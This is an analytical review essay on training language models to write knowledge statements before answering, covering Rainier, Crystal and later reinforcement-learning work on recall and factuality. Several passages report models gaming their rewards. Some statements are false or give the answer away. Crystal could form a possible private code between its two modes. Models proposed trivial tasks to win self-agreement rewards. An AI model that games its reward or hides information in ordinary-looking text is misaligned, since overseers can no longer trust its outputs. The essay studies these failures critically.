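The last reward ignores the wrong options, so a statement can score well by making every option more probable. In the second row, subtracting the probability without the statement can't change which statement is best for a question, because the subtracted amount is the same for every statement. The subtraction probably helps because it removes differences between easy and hard questions, which makes the differences between statements larger after rescaling. Liu and colleagues prefer their own reward because it did best on new datasets, but its lead there is at most 1.7 points, and without error bars it's hard to rely much on the ranking.

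### Other answering models

A model trained to supply knowledge to one frozen model might learn to produce phrases that affect only that model's answers. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave Rainier's statements to three other sizes of UnifiedQA and to another question-answering model, Unicorn. Accuracy rose for all of them, including one four times Rainier's size, and the gains were largest for weak models. This is decent evidence that Rainier's statements don't rely on tricks that work only on UnifiedQA-large, although UnifiedQA and Unicorn are both based on T5 and may share some of its quirks.

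More recent work has found transfer across a much wider gap between models. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small open models to write advice for a frozen commercial model, with a reward based only on that model's output. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 mini calculated a person's taxes from the filing instructions, then revised its answer after receiving the advisor's comments. It got 64.8% right alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. The same trained advisor raised the score of the stronger GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%, though the test had only 25 cases.

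In another task, the advisor helped models translate from Kalamang, a language with very few written resources. It raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. Asawa and colleagues explain that GPT-5 already had most of the knowledge that the advice supplied. This fits with Rainier's larger gains for weaker answering models. Whether a true and relevant statement is useful can depend on which model receives it.

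### Useful statements that are false or give away the answer

The reward doesn't depend on whether a statement is true. Suppose UnifiedQA wrongly picks "a swimsuit" over "a coat" for what people wear in the snow, with a margin of −1.2. If "Snow is cold" and "Snow is made of wool" both move the margin to +0.8, both earn 0.75. "Snow is white" is true, but it earns nothing if it leaves the margin unchanged. True statements often help, so the reward probably favours them somewhat, but only to the extent that they help UnifiedQA more than false ones do. Human judges still found a quarter of Rainier's selected statements false.

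In *Vera*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much this lowers accuracy. Vera is a model that rates the plausibility of a commonsense statement from 0 to 1. In their run, Rainier's statements raised UnifiedQA-large's accuracy from 60.45% to 61.78%. Discarding every statement that Vera rated at 0.5 or lower raised it to 64.88%, more than tripling the gain. If Rainier wrote only true statements, the filter should have helped little. However, some of the extra gain may come from Vera's own knowledge. Its training data included questions from 19 question-answering datasets, rewritten as true and false statements, and it answers such questions well by itself. If Rainier writes one statement in favour of each option, the filter will tend to keep the one that favours the correct option.

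Rainier can also earn a high reward by answering the question itself. Its input includes the options, and a statement that names the right one should push UnifiedQA toward it more than almost any other statement. One riddle describes a dead man in a shop with a postman, a milkman and a doctor, and asks who killed him. Rainier's "knowledge" was "The doctor is the one who killed the man." Some of the examples Liu and colleagues showed GPT-3 also come close to stating the answer. For a question about what can prevent food spoilage, the statement was "Dehydrating food is used for preserving food", and the correct option was "dehydrating food".

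Some of the improvement could come from Rainier choosing an option and passing it on in the form of a fact. A model of its size could certainly choose well enough to account for the gains. In the Crystal paper, Liu and colleagues trained T5-large to answer the same datasets directly, without any statements, and it got 65.07% over the ten parts, while Rainier and UnifiedQA together got 62.58%. We can't tell from the accuracy figures how much of the improvement comes from passing on answers and how much from supplying a missing premise.

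### Whose knowledge the statement reports

The reward addresses only one of the four questions about a knowledge statement, whether the answer depends on it. Measuring this requires the answering model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their strongest models. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trains a small advisor for Gemini and Claude without needing their probabilities. It points out that plausible advice may change nothing. If a model already searches for flights reliably but guesses the passenger's identifier when booking, more detailed advice about searching is correct but redundant, while advice to look up the identifier can prevent a failed booking.

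To choose which corrections the advisor should learn from, the program uses the advisor to compute the average log probability of the large model's response, once with the advice in the input and once without. It keeps a correction if the difference is large compared with the effect of advice from unrelated tasks. Corrections for moments when the advisor gave no advice skip this test. On tasks that require calling software tools, learning from corrections selected this way beat learning from the same number of randomly chosen ones by 2.5 to 4.9 points. However, the comparison measures how much the advice changes the advisor's prediction of the response, which may differ from its effect on the large model.

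It is harder to tell whether a statement reflects the model's own knowledge with Rainier than with a prompted GPT-3. Rainier's statements can draw on T5's original training text, on sentences copied from GPT-3, or on the answer keys, which influence training through the reward. Another experiment by Asawa and colleagues shows that a reward alone can supply new information. Their advisor model had to help another model write reviews for named users whose preferences were not in the prompt. The advisor learned those preferences from the scores, so its advice contained information that neither model had before training.

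Stage two adjusts the probabilities of Rainier's statements according to their effect on UnifiedQA. A high probability for "Garlic is a strong-smelling food", which Rainier wrote for a riddle about bad breath, could therefore mean that the model has learned something about garlic, or only that sentences like this one were rewarded. Asking Rainier other questions about garlic, in a form the reward did not influence, would give better evidence of what it has learned.

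UnifiedQA receives the statement but doesn't write it, so the statement can't be UnifiedQA's report on itself. Its answer may depend heavily on the sentence about garlic even if it would never have generated that sentence. UnifiedQA may equally have already encoded the fact but needed the sentence in its input to use it.

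## Training one model to write knowledge and answer from it

Crystal instead uses a single T5 model both to write the statement and to answer. Liu and colleagues trained it to write a statement of at most 32 tokens and then choose a letter, as in the cow example. Because the same parameters produce the statement and later use it, the statement could, at least in principle, report something the answering model holds.

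Liu and colleagues merged the writer and the answerer so that training could teach both which statements help and how to use them well. Rainier's training could teach only which statements help, because the parameters of its answerer, UnifiedQA, were fixed.

### Two losses, before and after imitation

As with Rainier, training starts with imitation. This time the statements come from the davinci version of GPT-3, which is much larger than the Curie version that Rainier copied. Crystal minimizes two losses:

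$$L_{\text{write}}=-\log p(k\mid q),\qquad L_{\text{answer}}=-\log p(a^*\mid q,k)$$

Here $k$ is one of GPT-3's 20 statements for the question $q$, and $a^*$ is the correct answer. The answer loss is 1.39 if Crystal assigns the correct letter a probability of 0.25, and 0.11 if that probability is 0.9.

In stage two, Crystal writes its own statements. The answer loss has the same form but uses these statements. PPO replaces imitation to improve how Crystal writes them. The reward is the same as Rainier's, except that the margins come from Crystal's own answer scores.

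The answer loss trains Crystal to output the correct answer whether or not the statement it wrote is useful. If Crystal writes "Cows eat grass" for the cow question, the loss still trains it to output G, "nutritious fluid", after that sentence. The more often this happens, the less weight Crystal should learn to give its own statements.

### Alternating between writing and answering

Crystal doesn't train on both losses at once. It spends 500 steps on writing, then 500 on answering, and repeats the cycle. Liu and colleagues compare this to expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting a model that contains a quantity nobody has observed. The unobserved quantity here is the statement, which the datasets don't contain. If every answer goes through some statement, the probability of the correct answer is

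$$p(a^*\mid q)=\sum_k p(k\mid q)\,p(a^*\mid q,k)$$

EM estimates how probable each hidden statement is, given the correct answer, and then updates the parameters as if those estimates were right. Suppose Crystal writes "Cows produce milk" with a probability of 0.2 and "Cows eat grass" with a probability of 0.8. It outputs the correct answer, G, with a probability of 0.9 after the sentence about milk and 0.3 after the one about grass. The total probability of G is then 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42. Given G, the probability that the hidden statement was the sentence about milk is 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43, more than double its original 0.2. PPO also makes Crystal more likely to write the sentence about milk, and the answering steps then train on the statements it now writes.

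Crystal's training schedule only loosely resembles EM, and Liu and colleagues claim no more than a resemblance. An EM cycle never makes the observed data less probable. Crystal's schedule has no such guarantee, partly because 500 steps of training on writing knowledge also change how the model answers. The measured benefit of alternating was small. With 770 million parameters, Crystal averaged 66.74% on development questions from the training datasets when training alternated in both stages, 66.66% when it alternated only in stage two, and 66.31% when it alternated in neither.

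### Sharing parameters

Training Crystal requires keeping two models in memory, instead of Rainier's four. One writes the statements, scores the answers and predicts the reward through an extra output layer. The other is a frozen copy of the stage-one model, used to compute the drift penalty. At 770 million parameters, this cut memory use from 153 to 129 GiB and the time per training iteration from 11 seconds to 7. Liu and colleagues could then train a version with 11 billion parameters on 64 GPUs.

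Using one model for both tasks also removes a safeguard. Rainier had to write sentences that a model with fixed parameters could already use. Crystal's two modes adapt to each other, so they could develop a private code, such as mentioning water whenever the third option is correct, and training would reinforce it in both modes. The drift penalty makes this less likely but doesn't rule out a code made of ordinary-looking sentences. One could test for such a code by giving Crystal's statements to an unrelated model, as Liu and colleagues did with Rainier's.

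### Why Crystal doesn't practise direct answering

Liu and colleagues left out a third loss, $-\log p(a^*\mid q)$, which would train Crystal to answer from the question alone, because they didn't want it to learn shortcuts that bypass the knowledge it writes. Adding this loss to stage one lowered the 770-million-parameter model's accuracy from 66.16% to 65.36%, close to the 65.07% of a model trained only on direct answering. They think shortcuts probably caused the drop. The extra task may also simply have interfered with the other two, and they tested the added loss at only one model size.

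Leaving the loss out makes Crystal less likely to learn the shortcut but doesn't prevent it. The input still includes the question and options, and when the statement is useless, Crystal can lower its answer loss only by relying on them.

The omission also makes the reward harder to interpret. The reward compares the margin with and without a statement, but Crystal is never trained to answer without one, so its margin on the question alone may be lower than it would be with that training. Every statement would then look more helpful than it is, and a positive reward would be weaker evidence that the statement supplied something the model lacked.

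### Where the accuracy comes from

The table compares Crystal with T5 models of the same size that Liu and colleagues trained to answer the same questions directly. The figures are average accuracies on development questions.

| Parameters | Training datasets: direct | Crystal, stage one only | Crystal, both stages | 15 new datasets: direct | Crystal, both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
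| 770 million | 65.07 | 66.16 | 66.74 | 60.93 | 62.95 |
| 3 billion | 75.84 | 77.79 | 78.33 | 67.73 | 72.06 |
| 11 billion | 82.49 | 84.08 | 84.58 | 76.83 | 80.37 |

Crystal beats direct answering at every model size, and by more on datasets it wasn't trained on, whereas Rainier's gains shrank on new datasets. But Crystal's gain on new datasets is very uneven. For the largest model, three of the 15 account for more than two thirds of it: PROST, which tests physical reasoning (from 44.4% to 59.4%), NumerSense (from 30.5% to 41.5%) and Com2Sense, which consists of paired true and false claims (from 75.5% to 85.9%). On four others, Crystal does slightly worse than direct answering.

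Stage two adds only 0.5 to 0.6 points for Crystal on the training datasets, roughly a fifth to a third of the total gain. Reinforcement learning probably contributes even less, because stage two also includes further supervised training on the correct answers. For Rainier, stage two added 3.4 points. I'd expect Rainier's gain to be larger, since it could raise UnifiedQA's accuracy only by writing better statements, whereas Crystal can learn the datasets' answers directly.

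The remaining 1.1 to 2.0 points are already present after stage one. Some of this gain could come from GPT-3, which may have passed on facts that T5 never learned. Crystal's training also pairs each question with many different statements, which could make the answers harder to memorize. At test time, Crystal writes ten statements and combines the resulting predictions, while the direct model answers once. Combining several predictions often helps even when the inputs differ in ways that don't matter.

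The published ablations don't separate these explanations. One useful experiment would have Crystal answer with ten statements written for other questions, which would keep the averaging but remove the relevant knowledge. Another would train a model to imitate GPT-3's statements but have it answer without writing any. If either matched Crystal's usual performance, the statements written at test time couldn't be the source of the gain.

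### What "feedback given by itself" leaves out

Liu and colleagues describe Crystal as "reinforced with feedback given by itself". Crystal does produce the scores, but the correct answers come from the dataset, and the program needs them to compute the margin.

The answer key also rewards statements that give away the answer, as it did for Rainier. Suppose that without a statement, "nutritious fluid" trails "pork" with a margin of −2. "Cows produce milk" raises the margin to +1 and gets a reward of 0.86. "Nutritious fluid comes from cows" raises it to +3 and gets 0.98, close to the maximum, although it contains no premise. EM would also favour this sentence, because it makes the correct answer most probable. Such statements become still more effective as Crystal's answering mode learns that a statement naming an option is usually right, an adaptation that Rainier's answering model couldn't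 make.

This does seem to happen, since experts labelled 19% of a sample of Crystal's statements as trivial paraphrases of the question and the predicted answer. When such a statement precedes a correct answer, the model has in effect answered directly, because it selected the answer while writing the "knowledge" and only copied it in the second pass.

It isn't always clear what counts as smuggling. One question in the sample asks what an alpha particle contains besides two protons. Crystal wrote that alpha particles consist of two protons and two neutrons. That gives the answer away, but it's also the fact the question asks for, and no weaker premise is obvious. Hiding the answer options from the writer would prevent some smuggling, but it would also prevent useful statements. A writer who saw only "How do you make an outdoor pillow?" couldn't guess that the relevant fact is the hardness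 of tin cans.

### Rewarding recall without checking the text

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 moved from multiple-choice commonsense questions to factual questions with no options, which the model has to answer from its parameters. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer immediately, without writing any knowledge first. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, even though the researchers had removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training data.

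The training mostly made facts easier to recall. When Yang and colleagues allowed 256 attempts per question, the untrained models usually found the correct answers too. The most useful training questions were ones that the untrained model had failed in all 128 sampled attempts. These made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone gave about 83% of the full gain. This worked because correct answers still appeared occasionally during training, and the reward could then reinforce them. The training did not help on SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts that the untrained models almost never got right.

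Another possible reason reinforcement learning adds so little to Crystal is that multiple-choice questions already list the correct answer, so better recall helps less.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested more directly whether such training improves access to old knowledge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on rare facts it had probably never seen, then tested it on unrelated facts that are common in training text but it had failed to recall in three attempts. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised its score from 0% to 10.1%, while supervised training on the same rare facts raised it to only 1%. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly sampling from the current model. Training on its own correct outputs raised the score to 2.4% when done once and to 9.6% when repeated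 with new outputs throughout training.

Other researchers reward the answer but let the model write first. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0.5 for an output that contained the answer, with a small penalty for the wrong format. The reward didn't depend on the reasoning trace. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 60.1% to 70.0% by the paper's more lenient measure, but the traces didn't look consistently better. The trained model often stated the correct answer earlier in the trace, as one would expect if most of the improvement were in recall rather than in the knowledge written beforehand.

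Written facts can help even when they don't give away the answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) extracted the facts from Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces and removed every statement linking the question to the correct answer or to the model's own answer. Given the remaining facts, the model recovered most of the benefit of reasoning with reasoning switched off, measured by whether any of several attempts was correct. Crystal's results lack this control. But when Gekhman and colleagues replaced each trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Some of the gain from writing must come from the extra computation (or from a model trained to reason doing better in that mode), regardless of the text's content.

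Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that rewarding only the answer doesn't reliably make it depend on the model's written reasoning (its trace). This dependence fell during training on 19 of 40 puzzle and maths tasks. They then added two rewards. One is for traces that affect the model's answer, and the other is for traces from which another model can work out the answer after it has been deleted from the trace. Both properties improved and accuracy held up. The deletion removes only exact matches, so a paraphrase of the answer could remain, and neither reward tests whether the trace is true.

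### Rewarding statements that pass a check

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) splits the model's reasoning trace into single claims, checks each against an external knowledge base, and adds the share of supported claims to the reward. A correct final answer scores 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model answered about 1.7% of the questions correctly, or five out of 300, both before and after. Refusing is better than inventing an answer, but the training didn't make the model recall more. The reward explains this well enough, because with the other terms equal, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the model has more than a two-in-three chance of being right.

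*KnowRL*'s factual reward also doesn't require claims to be relevant. A trace containing the claims that cows are mammals and have four legs would get the full factuality score on the cow question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) identifies this problem in long answers, where a model can raise its score by adding true but irrelevant claims. Its reward therefore includes relevance and detail as well as accuracy.

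Some methods check each sentence of the trace. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), a language model judges whether supplied evidence entails each sentence, and the reward combines these judgements with the correctness of the answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also cuts the trace off when it detects an unfaithful sentence and has the model try again from the preceding sentences. Both could catch Rainier's invented facts if the evidence covered them. But because they check sentences against outside text, a model could be rewarded for a sentence that it contradicts everywhere else.

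*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to rewarding demonstrated knowledge. Before training, the researchers sample eight responses to each query from the base model, extract the claims and keep those that Wikipedia supports. During training, the model's reward rises when its answer includes these facts and falls when it contradicts them. A separate model also scores the truth of its claims. The reward for facts applies only to the final answer, not to the reasoning trace. The standard for what the model "knows" is also low, because a fact can count after appearing in just one of the eight responses. The model that placed Local H in four different cities could still be credited with knowing one of them, if Wikipedia supported it.

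Only one of these methods uses feedback from the model alone. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025), a different method with the same name, has a model propose tasks that it classes as feasible or infeasible for itself. The model then judges each task eight times, and the reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority, with no answer key. On a test of whether the model's later judgements match its own proposals, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 33.6% to 43.0%. The training improved more than self-agreement, since the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also rose from 56.1% to 63.1% on an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions.

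Kale and Dhami noticed that the models learned to propose trivially easy or overly complex tasks, on which agreement is easy to reach, and had to add filters that remove repetitive tasks, garbled text and giveaway keywords such as "video". The filters can't detect a model that is consistently mistaken about itself, because eight identical wrong judgements earn the full reward.

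## True statements followed by wrong answers

A model can write a true statement about a question and still answer the question incorrectly. Liu and colleagues give an example in which Crystal was asked whether an anemometer measures wind direction, wind speed, air pressure or air temperature. Crystal wrote "An anemometer measures wind speed and direction" and then answered "air pressure". The T5 model they had trained to answer directly chose "wind speed", which is correct.

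Crystal's statement is true or nearly true. The basic instrument measures only speed, but many modern ones also record direction. The statement rules out air pressure and air temperature, but leaves both speed and direction as possible answers because it mentions both. If Crystal had used its statement and picked at random between those two, it would have had an even chance of being right.

Liu and colleagues think that Crystal failed to incorporate the statement. That is the most likely explanation, but Crystal could also have used the statement badly, for example by ruling out both speed and direction because they fit equally well and only one option can be correct. The output would look the same in both cases. The statement may also have done no harm, since the correct direct answer came from a different model.

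Even when a statement is true, four things can go wrong between the question and the answer:

- The model doesn't select the knowledge that the question needs. For a question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, Crystal wrote "Iron particles are affected by heat." The useful fact is that particles move faster when they get hotter.
- The statement doesn't discriminate between the options. For a question about what people call frilled sharks and angler fish because they live so far down, Crystal wrote "Deep sea animals are found in the ocean." So are "fish", which was another option.
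- The model ignores the statement, as Crystal probably did with the anemometer.
- The model misapplies the statement. Bian and colleagues asked ChatGPT what would *not* be true of a basketball that had a hole in it but kept its general shape, and supplied the explanation that air can't stay in an object with a hole. ChatGPT chose "punctured" instead of "full of air". It connected the hole with escaping air correctly, but lost track of the "not".

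Better statements would help when knowledge is missing or doesn't distinguish between the answer choices, but not when a model ignores or misapplies the statements it has generated. None of these failures guarantees a wrong answer. Crystal answered the questions about iron and deep-sea animals correctly, and ignoring a statement can be useful. When asked what is needed to calculate the length from the big toe to the little toe, Crystal generated "A calculator is used to calculate lengths" but chose the tape measure.

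### How often Crystal's statements support its answers

Liu and colleagues asked three experts in language processing to compare Crystal's statements with its answers on 100 questions, four from each of 25 datasets. Every expert labelled all 100.

| Relation of the statement to Crystal's answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Supports the answer in a non-trivial way | 34% |
| Trivially paraphrases the question and the answer | 19% |
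| On the same topic, but can't support or refute any option | 31% |
| Repeats information from the question | 5% |
| Unrelated to the question, or contradicts the answer | 11% |

The paper concludes that the reasoning process "has good interpretability in the majority of cases". The share is 53% if trivial paraphrases are counted and about a third if they aren't. A trivial paraphrase agrees with the answer but gives a reader little reason to believe it. With only 100 examples, the margin of error on 53% is about ten points either way, so even the higher figure doesn't establish a majority.

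The experts agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53. Kappa compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ that one would expect if the experts had assigned the same labels in the same proportions but at random:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

If the shares in the table reflect how often the experts used each label, chance agreement would be about 26%. A kappa of 0.53 then implies that two experts gave the same statement different labels about 35% of the time, which is a lot when the conclusion depends on the distinction between "trivial" and "supports".

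The anemometer statement would count as contradicting the answer, because it supports a different option. Such cases make up at most 11% of the sample, so Liu and colleagues can fairly call them exceptional. More often, in 36% of the sample, the statement has no bearing on the answer and merely stays on topic or repeats the question.

Crystal must often answer correctly without a supporting statement. Over the 25 datasets, the smallest version gets about 64% of the questions right and the largest about 82%. If the sample is typical, only 53% of the answers have any support from the statement. So even if every supported answer were correct, 11% to 29% of all questions would have a correct answer that the statement doesn't support, depending on which version the experts examined. In those cases the model presumably relied on the question and its options alone.

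The labels also describe only how the statement relates to the answer. A reader can argue from "Audiences watch plays in auditoriums" to "crowd", so the statement counts as supporting the answer whether or not Crystal's answer depended on it.

### When Rainier's statements spoil an answer

UnifiedQA answers questions both with and without Rainier's statements, which shows whether a statement changed the answer. In their earlier paper, Liu and colleagues had three experts judge the selected statements for up to 100 questions from each of eight benchmarks. The experts didn't know whether a statement had corrected UnifiedQA's answer or made it wrong.

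They judged 64% of the statements true and 25% false, and couldn't settle the other 11%, for instance because a statement was ambiguous or depended on culture. They considered 58% helpful and 24% harmful. Some of the statements they judged true are debatable. They accepted "Reptiles are the ancestors of all mammals", though biologists no longer classify the early ancestors of mammals as reptiles.

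In this sample, 420 statements had changed UnifiedQA's answer from wrong to right, and 246 had changed it from right to wrong. The experts judged 84% of the first group helpful and 62% of the second harmful. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the statements' effects on the model align well with human judgement. That seems right for the first group, but the experts saw no harm in 38% of the second, or about 93 statements.

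The sample probably included only statements that had changed an answer, because 666 changes in at most 800 ordinary questions would be implausibly many. If those 666 are the whole sample, the experts judged about 386 statements helpful, and about 353 of these had corrected an answer. The other 33 or so made UnifiedQA switch from the right answer to a wrong one, even though the experts thought they would help. UnifiedQA's answer changed in these cases, so it either misapplied the statements or responded to something other than their meaning, such as a word that made a wrong option more probable.

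False statements can't explain all the spoiled answers either. The experts judged about 167 of the 666 statements false. Even if every one of those had spoiled an answer, about 80 of the 246 spoiled answers would have followed a statement that the experts judged true or couldn't judge.

These proportions cover only statements that the most-confident-answer rule selected from ten candidates and that changed UnifiedQA's answer. They therefore don't show how often a typical statement from Rainier is true, and they provide little information about statements that left the answer unchanged.

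### What ChatGPT knew and what it could use

Bian and colleagues studied the same steps in ChatGPT in 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. The model is long obsolete, but the study is still useful because it separates selecting knowledge, stating it correctly and using it. It used 20 questions from each of 11 datasets, chosen where possible so that ChatGPT had answered half correctly and half incorrectly.

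The researchers first asked ChatGPT what knowledge each question required. It listed 855 pieces of knowledge, about four per question, and human judges decided which were needed and what was missing. Average recall, the share of the needed knowledge that ChatGPT listed, was 84.42%. Average precision, the share of its list that was needed, was 55.88%. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses this comparison.)

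The recall figure probably overstates how well ChatGPT did. A model can score high by naming the right subjects without stating any fact about them, as ChatGPT did with the materials for the outdoor pillow.

ChatGPT selected knowledge better for questions it had answered correctly, but not on every dataset. Its combined score (F1) was 88 on the OpenBookQA questions it got right and 43 on those it got wrong. On NumerSense, both scores were 58. Each group had only about ten questions, so results from a single dataset are weak evidence. Across the 11 datasets, F1 correlated with accuracy at 0.77, which Bian and colleagues take as evidence that awareness of the necessary knowledge matters for answering. But difficult questions could also lower both F1 and accuracy without either causing the other.

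Next, the researchers turned the items on ChatGPT's lists into questions, such as whether it understood what an outdoor pillow is. On average, they judged 82.66% of its 775 descriptions correct, with results ranging from 54.92% on Social IQA to 95.83% on ARC. About a quarter of the descriptions contained irrelevant or misleading information, and another 15% were too general to help.

These truth judgements depended partly on the answer key. When describing an outdoor pillow, ChatGPT wrote that blowing into a trash bag might create a cushion-like surface, but one unlikely to be durable or comfortable for long. The researchers marked this incorrect because it contradicted the expected answer, although it seems reasonable as a statement about trash bags.

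The accuracy of the descriptions correlated at only 0.40 with the accuracy of the answers. On MC-TACO, the benchmark about time, 86.25% of the descriptions were correct, but ChatGPT answered only 52% of the questions correctly. Bian and colleagues interpret this as a gap between having knowledge and using it. The MC-TACO result fits that interpretation well, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. With only 11 datasets, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.81, so 0.40 isn't clearly different from the correlation of 0.77 for selecting knowledge.

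In a more direct test, Bian and colleagues put the descriptions in front of the original questions and had ChatGPT answer again. Across all the datasets, this corrected 28 of 99 wrong answers and made 24 of 121 right ones wrong. There was a net gain of four only because the sample contained so many wrong answers. ChatGPT normally got about 75% of these questions right, and at the same rates of change on each dataset, its accuracy would have fallen by about 8 points. This is a rough estimate from small samples. The researchers also didn't report asking the questions again without the descriptions, so some of the changes could be ordinary variation between attempts.

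ChatGPT sometimes kept a wrong answer because it misjudged the task, rather than because it failed to use its knowledge in the usual sense. The question about the tin can and the trash bag required it to pick the better of two poor options. It refused to choose, both before and after seeing its own descriptions, and recommended weather-resistant fabric with proper stuffing. In the main test, it declined to answer 13 of 100 Social IQA questions for lack of information, and the researchers counted these refusals as wrong answers.

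Bian and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's own descriptions didn't help because the model already had the knowledge in them. To test whether good outside knowledge would help more, they gave ChatGPT human-written explanations for ten CommonsenseQA questions it had got wrong. ChatGPT corrected four answers with one set of explanations and eight with another. Such explanations can give away the answer, as Molfese and colleagues pointed out, so the remaining errors are more informative than the corrections. In the basketball case, ChatGPT had a true, relevant fact in its input and repeated it in its explanation, but still gave the wrong answer.

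### Defining a concept and applying it

Newer models make fewer mistakes on these benchmarks, and researchers have looked for the same gap elsewhere. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models define a concept with how well they use it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, impressive facades with nothing behind them.

Their argument starts from how exams work. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it incorrectly and will also write incorrect haikus. Because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of consistent ways, an examiner can find a misunderstanding with a few questions. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept, a function that labels every relevant text as valid or invalid, and let $F_h$ be the set of interpretations that people might have. A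 keystone set $S$ is a smallest set of texts for which

$$f\in F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

So a person who gets everything in $S$ right must have understood the concept. But a model might interpret the concept in a way that is outside $F_h$, and it could then get everything in $S$ right and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

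They used the definition as the keystone and tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers gave the same model three tasks: deciding whether an example fits the concept, producing an example under certain constraints, and editing a text so that it does or doesn't fit.

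| Task after a correct definition | Reported potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classify an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row differs because Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate for yes-or-no tasks, so that random guessing gets a rate of 1. The rate of 0.55 therefore means that models classified about 72% of the examples correctly.

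A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to this doubling, but it mistakenly also halves the figures for producing and editing examples, which Mancoridis and colleagues hadn't doubled. More importantly, it argues that people often have the same gap. Students memorize definitions for exams without being able to apply them, and many people can give good examples of something they couldn't define. According to the reply, people probably wouldn't be wrong as often as the models, but without a human comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the gap is specific to models.

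Mancoridis and colleagues address part of this. They simulated a stricter test by requiring correct classifications as well as a correct definition, and performance on further questions improved only modestly. They also print mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but selected examples don't show how often models make such mistakes. Some of the tasks are hard for people too, such as judging from a Reddit post whether its author shows "naive cynicism". Others require more than understanding the concept. For example, a model that understands equilibria could still get the arithmetic wrong when constructing a game whose equilibrium has a player choose an action with a given probability.

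The formal definition has a similar problem. It requires an interpretation to be correct for every possible text, so a person who understands haikus but once miscounts a syllable would fail it too. Telling a misunderstanding from a slip requires checking whether the errors form a pattern.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to that. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, and the same model was then asked in a separate query whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o disagreed with its own earlier output in about 32% of cases, and the reasoning model o3-mini in 1.5%. The average across models was 11%. The LessWrong reply calls this an interesting way to measure understanding. It needs no human baseline, because a model that contradicts itself must have been wrong at least once.

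The models also graded their own answers to questions they had written. In one case, Claude correctly stated that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question asking how two people are related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather, and answered "third cousins". This answer was correct, but Claude rejected it when asked to grade it. Across all the models, about 31% of grades differed from what they would have been if the model had carried out each step correctly.

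These results differ from the anemometer case in what the model sees when it answers. In the classification task, for example, the model gets the name of the concept and an example, but apparently not the definition it wrote earlier. The experiment therefore shows that a correct definition is poor evidence that the model can apply the concept, but not how well the model would apply it with the definition in the input.

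In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested models with questions about what people believe and how they will act. A story might mention that the milk in a sealed carton has gone off. One question is whether the shopper knows this, and another is whether she will buy the milk. On the SimpleToM benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states correctly but only 28.9% of those about behaviour.

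The behaviour questions have two options, so guessing would have scored 50%. The model reliably chose the wrong one, perhaps because it predicted behaviour from what the story reveals instead of what the character knows. Accuracy rose to 63.2% when the researchers added a reminder of the character's mental state. This suggests that much of the failure came from not using the relevant knowledge. Even then, more than a third of the answers were wrong, so having the knowledge in the input wasn't enough.

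Showing the model an answered question from a related scenario raised its accuracy on behaviour to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy from 26.2% to 14.0% on whether the behaviour was reasonable. Saxena and colleagues caution that an improvement doesn't prove the model already had all the required knowledge, because the added material may have supplied some of it.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the benchmark. Across the three models tested, it ranged from 21 to 72 points on SimpleToM but was at most 8.5 points on OpenToM, where one model did slightly better at applying beliefs than at recognizing attitudes. All three were fairly small open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the strongest systems may not show such a large gap on SimpleToM.

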